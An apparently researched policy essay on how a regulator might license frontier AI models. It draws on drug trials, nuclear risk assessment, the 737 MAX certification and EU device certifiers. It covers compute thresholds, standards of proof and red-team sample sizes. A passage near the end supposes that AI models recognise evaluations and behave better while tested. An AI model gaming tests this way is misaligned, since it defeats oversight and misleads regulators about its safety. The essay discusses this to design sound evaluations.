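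Not every measure of performance is a good substitute for compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into a useful assistant. Kaplan objected that much of a model's ability comes from that later training. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more later training, which Kaplan thinks could create risks of its own.

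Company size is easier to check but less closely related to risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures such as headcount, because small companies like DeepSeek can build powerful models, while a huge retailer might be covered for experimenting with a chatbot. A firm can also avoid a size threshold by moving its AI work into a separate company, unless the rule counts all companies under common ownership together.

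AI spending and AI revenue are better targeted. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed regulating developers with more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), a Chinese report. Who needs a licence under such a rule depends on how the thresholds are combined. If exceeding any one is enough, a start-up with no revenue needs a licence as soon as it trains a large model. If a firm has to exceed both a compute threshold and a financial one, the start-up is exempt, even if its model is as dangerous as Anthropic's.

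The last option is to look at how many people use a model. The EU can consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with their number, such as biased hiring decisions, but a terrorist group needs only one account. It also works poorly for models with published weights, because the developer may not know how many people run them.

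A rule can instead cover only certain intended uses, as medical device law does, but then a firm can declare a harmless use and sell the product to customers who use it for something riskier. American manufacturers got stents cleared for use in bile ducts, but doctors widely put them in arteries.

Someone other than the firm should be able to check whatever measure is used to decide who needs a licence. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but largely leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit.

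Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a cheap first filter. Developers would report any model above a fairly low compute threshold, and the regulator would test those models to decide which ones need a licence. A developer whose harmless model exceeded the threshold would then face a test instead of a full application. But the threshold still has to be low enough to include the dangerous models, and setting it that low gets harder every year.

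### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

Suppose that in January 2027 it takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Legislators require a licence above 10²⁶ operations, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. The costs below assume $14 million for every 10²⁵ operations, roughly the cost of renting suitable chips at $2 an hour each.

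| January | Operations needed | Rough cost | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $700 million | Yes |
| 2028 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | $117 million | No |
| 2029 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | $19 million | No |
| 2030 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | No |

The threshold stops working after about 11 months. In general, if the dangerous model needs *C* operations at the start and the threshold is *T*, the threshold lasts

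*ln(C/T) / ln 6* years.

Legislators could initially set the threshold 100 times below the danger level, but even that would work for only about two years and seven months, and it would cover many harmless models in the meantime.

The real decline may be less steady. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, the 2030 figure is probably too low, because a $3 million run would benefit less from them. A sixfold average also need not hold for a particular skill, such as virology.

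To keep covering the virus model, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year. But Our World in Data estimates that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a regulator that wanted to cover only the largest few models would have to raise the threshold. The investor David Sacks had this second aim in mind when he complained in October 2026 that a bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks is probably right that ordinary start-ups will pass 10²⁵. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading companies or a fixed level of danger, and legislators should say which.

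### Writing the rule for updates

If changing a compute threshold requires a new statute, the change will usually come too late. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold and add other benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators also have the power to replace compute as the measure, since no threshold for training compute will deal with a developer that has moved its compute from training to use.

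The regulator also needs information about models below the threshold so that it can tell if they become dangerous. Public estimates are a poor substitute. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Nesov first guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for its Opus 4 models, then lowered the estimate after Kaplan's statement. Requiring developers to report compute and test results, starting well below the licensing threshold, would provide much of the missing information.

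Any threshold will misclassify some models. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a dangerous model trained with less than the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can then designate it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

Finally, the rule needs a deadline for each update and a default that applies if the regulator misses it. The FDA could have demanded full applications for metal-on-metal hips decades before it did, but no default took effect while it waited. An AI law could divide the compute threshold by six every January unless the regulator publishes reasons for a different figure. Developers would know the schedule before they started a training run, and a regulator that did nothing would have too many models to test rather than too few.

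## Setting the standard of proof

Once a regulator knows which products need a licence, it has to decide how strong the evidence of safety must be before it grants one. The right standard depends partly on how much harm it would do to license an unsafe product or refuse a safe one, and partly on what the available evidence can show. That evidence can often show little about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

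### Four kinds of evidence

Compliance with a prescriptive code is the easiest evidence to check. A code sets specific requirements, such as how thick a boiler's walls must be for a given pressure. The inspector only has to measure the wall, and the manufacturer knows in advance what will pass. Boiler codes work well because engineers wrote them after thousands of boilers had exploded. But a regulator can't tell from compliance alone how likely the next explosion is, and a code may miss the dangers of designs conceived after it was written. Regulators have no comparable history of frontier AI accidents on which to base a code.

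Controlled trials are the standard evidence for medicines. Researchers give a drug to a random half of the patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to the rest, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. These trials provide very good evidence about common effects but poor evidence about rare ones. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and 2,500 people take it in a trial, there is a 78% chance that it kills none of them. As a rule of thumb, if *n* patients take a drug and none die, researchers can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below 3/*n*, or about 1 in 830 for this trial.

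There are too few reactors for a trial of this kind, so nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened from the chances of the smaller failures that would cause it. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 10 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the reactor loses all power with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 a year, or once in 100,000 years. But if a flood cuts the outside power and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the true rate is about 100 times higher. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators. Risk assessment can estimate probabilities far too small for any trial to measure, but only for accidents that engineers think to include. It also needs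 failure rates for the parts, and nobody has these for the parts of an AI model.

A safety case can draw on all of this evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes them as documents that developers maintain from the start of development until the system is scrapped. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot help an amateur make a virus, and that even if it could, its safeguards would block the request. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. Evidence for the first might come from comparing how amateurs perform with and without the model, and evidence for the second from experts trying to get past the safeguards.

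The weakness of a safety case is that the applicant writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that a careful one would have identified the fire risk in time to prevent the accident.

### When to approve

No amount of evidence makes a product certainly safe, so the regulator needs a rule for when the evidence is good enough. If it approves the product, the expected loss is the probability that the product is unsafe times the cost of a false approval. If it refuses, the expected loss is the probability that the product is safe times the cost of a false refusal. It should approve when the first loss is smaller:

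*P(unsafe) × cost of false approval < P(safe) × cost of false refusal*

A regulator should approve a technology if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the cost of a false approval divided by the cost of a false refusal. If wrongly approving a chlorine plant would cost $1 billion and wrongly refusing it would cost $50 million, *L* is 20, and the regulator should approve the plant if the probability that it is unsafe is below about 4.8%. If *L* is 100, the limit is just under 1%.

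Evidence changes these probabilities through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

*odds of unsafe after the test = odds before × P(result if unsafe) / P(result if safe)*

A test result that is ten times as likely from a safe product as from an unsafe one divides the odds that the product is unsafe by ten. If safe and unsafe products pass a test equally often, passing it is no evidence of safety, however hard the test looks.

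In practice, a refusal is often a request for more evidence, which usually costs less than a permanent refusal. The regulator therefore has to decide how much testing to require as well as where to set the pass mark.

### How strict a drug trial should be

Drug regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes a trial, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead calculated the error rates that would minimise expected harm to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which has few good treatments, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the usual rate. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, about half the usual rate.

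An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method in detail. It assumes that half of the drugs entering a trial work, and it measures harm to each patient on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The side effects of an ineffective drug count as a harm of 0.07. The harm from missing an effective drug equals the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Severity accounts for existing treatments, which helps explain prostate cancer's low score. The model also includes a penalty for larger trials, because they delay effective drugs for everyone.

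These are some of the 2015 results:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 27.9% error rate for pancreatic cancer is high partly because a useless drug does a dying patient fairly little extra harm. With the harms weighted this way, the regulator should approve the drug unless there is still at least a 91% chance after the trial that it doesn't work. Much of the 27.9% also comes from using a smaller trial to save time. If the pancreatic trial were as large as the prostate one, the same formula would give an error rate of about 5%.

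The result is also sensitive to the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten worked, the best error rate for a pancreatic trial of the same size would fall from about 28% to about 9%. The model probably also overstates the benefit of a successful drug. It treats missing one as a loss to the patient equal to the full severity of the disease, but many cancer drugs add only months of life. The case for a looser standard for deadlier diseases still holds, but 28% looks too high.

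Whatever standard the regulator chooses, applicants need to know it before they start a trial. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials for drugs and vaccines, 16 years after similar guidance for medical devices. As *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) explains, drug developers want such rules because trials are expensive and slow, while the FDA wants to stay flexible.

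### How many clean tests an AI model needs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same decision rule to red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal. The regulator should approve the model only if the test results are at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

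If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 1% after 459 tests, which seems to be enough, but Kaur puts the number of tests needed at 915.

The difference comes from what counts as safe. The simple calculation assumes that a safe model never fails. Kaur assumes that it fails half as often as an unsafe one, or once in 200 prompts. After 459 tests, this safe model has only a 10% chance of a clean record itself. The clean record is therefore about 10 times as likely from the safe model, when the regulator needs 100. The number of tests has to satisfy

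*(0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ ≤ 0.01*

and the smallest such number is 915. Rarer failures need far more tests:

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Clean tests needed if a safe model never fails | Clean tests needed if a safe model fails half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

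A regulator that demanded 915 clean tests would turn away almost every safe model, because Kaur's safe model has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. It would do better to run more tests and allow some failures. With 5,000 tests, for example, it could accept up to 29 harmful answers and still have evidence of at least 100 to 1. About 82% of safe models and fewer than 1 in 500 unsafe ones would then pass.

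The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. One rude answer in 10,000 hardly matters. But if a model gives out instructions for a weapon once in every 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting them.

These sample sizes also assume that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group. The regulator would then need about 3.4 times as many prompts, or roughly 3,100 instead of 915.

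Better tests can help more than bigger ones. Kaur imagines a team of experts whose attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Three independent failed campaigns reduce them by a factor of 729. But if the same team could break 85% of safe models, a failed campaign would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur invented these percentages. To measure real ones, the team would have to attack models already known to be dangerous or safe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with known dangerous abilities but almost never report how often their testers detect them.

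### Using the cost of applying as a screen

The standard of proof also affects who applies. Suppose a test costs *c*, approval is worth *R*, and an unsafe product passes with probability *a*. A firm that knows its product is unsafe expects to gain *aR* − *c* by applying, so it stays away only if

*aR < c*

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a $10 million drug trial that 5% of ineffective drugs pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a firm with an ineffective drug can expect a return of $5 million, half the cost of the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the firm can expect a profit of $40 million. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, all their makers apply, and the trial detects 80% of the effective drugs. Then 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective. Cutting the false positive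 rate from the usual 5% to 0.5% would make ineffective drugs unprofitable to test.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov used this reasoning to derive a standard of proof in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016). The highest error rate that still deters bad applicants is the cost of a trial divided by the value of approval, *c*/*R*. In a 2017 lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov estimated that late-stage trials cost $119.2 million on average and that approval was worth about $802 million, which gives a limit of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the limit falls to 2.7%. The most profitable products therefore need the strictest tests, even if they are no more dangerous than others.

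Bates and colleagues also examined three simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming total trial costs of $50 million. Their figures imply the following break-even points:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Value of approval above which testing a placebo pays |
|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 1 in 1,600 | $80 billion |
| A stronger result in one trial | 1 in 200 | $10 billion |
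| Success in either of two trials | 1 in 20 | $1 billion |

They estimate that a typical approved drug earns a profit of $1 billion to $10 billion. With profits that large, the first standard would deter companies from seeking approval for a placebo in almost all cases, and the last standard would in very few. The FDA rarely accepts evidence as weak as the last standard allows, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

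A looser standard of proof for pancreatic cancer drugs would probably attract more useless drugs. With a 27.8% error rate and a $50 million trial, a company could expect to profit from testing a placebo whenever approval was worth more than about $180 million. This is a strong objection to the loose standard, because Isakov and colleagues assume that the share of useless drugs stays the same when the standard changes.

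The FDA already relies on fewer studies than it used to. Robert Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that since 2017 new approvals have most often rested on one study. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026) now refers to a "one-trial approval standard". If the FDA replaced two trials with one and kept the usual 2.5% error rate, a placebo's chance of approval would rise from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. If this also halved the cost of testing, the break-even point would fall from $80 billion to $1 billion. A stricter pass mark for the single trial could prevent much of this.

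A standard can also be so strict that it deters some firms with good products. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count an effective drug that nobody submits as an error, just like one that the regulator rejects. Deterrence matters most for low-priced drugs and drugs for rare diseases, where approval is worth little compared with the cost of a trial. In their model, the usual 5% threshold fits the median revenues in three drug categories fairly well. They also note that loosening the threshold can backfire, because firms may respond by running smaller trials that are less likely to detect a real benefit.

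Firms can screen themselves only to a limited extent. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works, although they have many abandoned candidates they could submit if the odds were good enough. Their figures also leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which deter bluffing. Tetenov shows that, under some further assumptions, the screen still works when firms are unsure about their products, as long as their beliefs are realistic. It would therefore not deter an AI developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless.

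AI tests are also cheap compared with the value of approval. If testing costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the screen works only if an unsafe model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Repeated attempts do not change this condition if each costs the full amount. But a developer that can adjust its model slightly and resubmit it for almost nothing may keep trying until it passes. The regulator could charge a large fee for each attempt, though that would also discourage small firms with safe models.

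### A menu of AI licences

An ordinary licence lets a firm sell as much as it likes if it passes and nothing if it fails. Bates and colleagues proposed a more flexible licence, described in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), under which permitted sales or profits grow with the strength of the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

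The regulator charges an entry fee, *C*, and offers a menu of licences. Each licence has a formula that converts test results into a limit on earnings, up to a maximum of *R*. The provider chooses a licence before the tests. The regulator allows any formula under which a model that breaks the rules would earn no more than *C* on average. A provider that knows its model breaks the rules therefore cannot expect to profit from any licence on the menu. The regulator doesn't need to know which licence suits a good model, because the provider makes that choice and bears the loss if it chooses badly.

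Suppose the fee is $15 million, the maximum is $250 million, and a model must answer more than 90% of a set of safety questions correctly. The provider could choose a pass-or-fail test that a bad model passes at most 6% of the time, since 6% of $250 million is $15 million. Or it could choose a series of bets, in which its earnings limit starts at $15 million, rises by 10% after each correct answer and falls by 90% after each wrong one. If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the limit gains nothing on average, because 0.9 × 10% equals 0.1 × 90%. If the model is always right, the limit reaches the maximum after 30 questions. A less confident provider could choose smaller bets, such as a 5% gain and a 45% loss.

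Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can deter every bad provider and keep every good one only if mixing bad models never produces a result that counts as good. A limit on a single average, such as the share of harmful answers, meets this condition, but a checklist of separate requirements often doesn't. Suppose a model must be at least 75% accurate for men and for women. One model scores 60% for men and 100% for women, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A provider that chooses between them at random for each question scores 80% for both groups and passes. The regulator can block this by treating every such mixture as a violation, but it would then also turn away an ordinary model that scored 80% for both.

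Singh and colleagues tested the idea on software that sorts photographs of birds, with a fee of 15 and earnings capped at 250. A model that often relied on the background to recognise waterbirds did not earn back its fee, while one trained to rely on it less reached the cap. The experiment was small, and a frontier developer may have other reasons to enter a market at a loss, such as gaining users before its competitors do. Like a threshold based on the number of users, a cap on earnings does little about a model that helps a single customer build a weapon.

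The regulator could also widen permission in steps. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to do this without making bad applications profitable. They use a running score of the evidence, under which a bad product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, and so on. With a $15 million entry cost, the regulator could allow a limited release worth $50 million at a score of 10 and a full release worth another $1 billion at 100. A bad applicant would expect to earn at most $5 million from the first step and $10 million from the second, which together only cover the entry cost. This holds even if the applicant can stop testing whenever it likes.

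### Unknown odds and misleading tests

The decision rule needs a starting estimate of how many products are unsafe, and nobody has a good one for a new technology. Experience may not provide one either because, as Tetenov points out, a working licensing scheme deters many bad products, so the regulator never sees how many there would have been without it. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) derives an upper limit on the share of approvals that are mistaken, but the regulator can infer such a limit only when a firm's decision to apply reveals something about its product.

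In red-teaming, a regulator should worry more about which failure rate it needs to rule out than about the starting odds or how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. In Kaur's example with a failure rate of 1 in 100, a regulator that thinks one model in ten is unsafe needs 478 clean tests, and one that thinks nine in ten are unsafe needs 1,351. Treating a false approval as 10,000 times worse than a false refusal, instead of 100 times, only doubles the original 915, while making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten.

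A bigger problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from users. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This may not matter much if the prompts resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. A model could refuse every harmful request in English and answer the same requests in another language, so passing any number of tests in English would not put an upper bound on its failure rate in the other language.

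Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unsafe model would do this throughout the evaluation. An unsafe model then has at least a 5% chance of a clean record, however many tests the regulator runs. Even if a safe model never fails, a clean record is at most 20 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. A regulator that needs a ratio of 100 to 1 cannot get it by adding tests of the same kind. It has to make the tests harder to recognise, or find evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested.

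## Choosing who checks the evidence

A regulator needs people who can test an aircraft or an AI model, or at least spot what is wrong with the applicant's own tests. Such people are scarce, and many already work for the companies that apply for licences. The regulator can hire its own experts, authorise some of the applicant's employees to act on its behalf, let the applicant pay a private certifier, or rely on an industry body that the government supervises. The last three options are forms of delegated review.

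| Who checks | Example | Who holds the expertise | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's staff | FDA drug reviewers | The regulator, if it can compete with industry salaries | Taxpayers and applicants | The regulator |
| The applicant's authorised employees | Boeing engineers who act for the aviation regulator | The applicant | The applicant | The employee, though the regulator can take the decision back |
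| Private certifiers | Europe's certifiers of medical devices | The certifiers, which serve many firms | The applicant, which chooses its certifier | The certifier, though the applicant can try another |
| A supervised industry body | FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers | The body, which can hire from the industry | Member firms | The body, subject to government review |

Applicants pay for much of the checking under every arrangement. Drug companies' fees, for example, cover a large part of the FDA's reviewing costs, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't ask another agency to approve its drug for the US market. An applicant has more power over a private certifier, which can lose its business by being strict, or over its own employees, who can lose a promotion for the same reason.

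### How the FAA delegated the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and for decades the agency has let manufacturers' engineers do much of the checking. Since 2009 it has authorised whole companies, including Boeing, to run this work. Selected employees on Boeing's payroll decide whether a design meets the FAA's rules. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX.

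The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing did not have to prove again that the parts unaffected by the changes were safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that this process worked well for assessing separate changes but not their combined effect. The chain of hip implants had a similar weakness.

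One change was larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. One faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down during a normal climb, and again after the pilots corrected it.

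### What the FAA did not learn

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces what Boeing knew about MCAS and when.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules didn't require Boeing to share the result.

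In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised employees agreed to the plan. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed time in a simulator.

Authorised employees noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the employee who raised them did not take them to the FAA.

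In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't find out about the redesign until after the first crash.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

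### How much delegation was to blame

The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Two checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose Boeing's engineers miss one dangerous flaw in ten, and the FAA's engineers independently miss one in ten. Then only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if the FAA works from a description that Boeing wrote, it will probably miss whatever Boeing left out, and close to one flaw in ten still gets past both.

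The House committee blamed excessive delegation and an FAA that had come to serve Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international panel also heard of undue pressure, but concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. It thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, and that some of them had little experience of the aircraft's key technology.

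Bringing all the work back inside the FAA would probably not have been enough, because the FAA's own officials made serious mistakes. They approved the removal of MCAS from the manual without asking enough questions. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation.

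### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and those employees may contact the agency directly. Companies may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

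These rules address the failures over MCAS quite directly, but they don't change who pays the employees. In 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, partly because the company still controlled salaries. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations also remain open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft under which Boeing certified the MAX.

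The FAA has returned some powers to Boeing. The agency took over the final safety check of each finished 737 MAX in 2019 and of each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA gave all of these checks back to Boeing because their findings were similar, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

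Alternating weeks is a good way to test whether a delegate catches common problems, but not rare ones. Boeing was building roughly 40 of these 737s a month, so each side would have checked about 200. If one aircraft in 500 had a particular serious defect, there was a 67% chance that none of the 200 had it. Boeing's staff also knew about the comparison, which may have made them more careful than usual. And these checks only establish whether an aircraft matches its approved design, so they would not have caught MCAS, which was part of that design.

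The FAA still does extensive reviews of its own. In October 2026 it cleared the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### Why aviation still delegates

Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate some of the checking, and the international panel saw this as a way for them to use expertise they lack. Modern aircraft contain so many specialised systems that a regulator would need a staff like a manufacturer's to check everything itself. The FAA struggles to fill its existing jobs, and Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) reports that it has too few inspectors to complete all its required inspections easily.

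The safety record under delegation is also very good. In its 2019 report, the panel counted one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one passenger death on American airlines in more than a decade. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, but nobody has blamed delegated certification for the crash.

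This record shows that flying can be very safe even when regulators delegate much of the checking. It can't show how much delegation contributes to that safety, because pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation have also improved. It also covers mostly familiar technology. MCAS was dangerous partly because Boeing put familiar software to a new use, and regulators have the most reason to do their own checking of new uses.

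### Europe's private certifiers

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check most medical devices that pose more than a minimal risk. National authorities appoint these bodies. Each manufacturer chooses and pays the one that checks its device, and can't sell the device without a certificate from that body.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 2010, when French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had audited the factory for years but announced its visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal hip implant that resembled recalled models and found a Slovak certifier willing to approve it.

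The EU passed a stricter regulation in 2017 that required more clinical evidence and surprise factory visits, and made every certifier reapply for authorisation. When the rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old system. These certifiers also had to recertify devices already on sale.

Certifiers fell far behind, according to the European Commission's figures. Manufacturers held about 23,000 old certificates, almost all due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications for new ones, and certifiers had granted 1,990. At that rate, certifiers expected to grant about 7,000 by the deadline, less than a third of the number needed. Each certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Manufacturers were partly to blame, because many applied late or sent incomplete files.

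Some firms stopped selling older devices instead of paying to recertify them, and children's heart specialists warned that they could lose equipment for rare conditions. In 2023 the EU extended the recertification deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. The extension kept products in hospitals, but it also let firms continue selling devices that nobody had checked against the new standard.

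In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform. If the European Parliament and national governments agree, it would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and reduce routine audits. This should shorten the queue. It would also remove some of the checks that the EU added after the implant scandal, so its effect on safety will depend heavily on whether certifiers use the time they save to examine the riskiest devices.

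Europe made the mistake of tightening the standard while cutting the number of certifiers. An AI regulator could easily do the same, because so few people know how to test frontier models. It would be safer to count the available reviewers first and phase in the requirement as more qualify.

### A FINRA for AI

American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Members fund FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

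In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the industry down if necessary. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering its own version that month.

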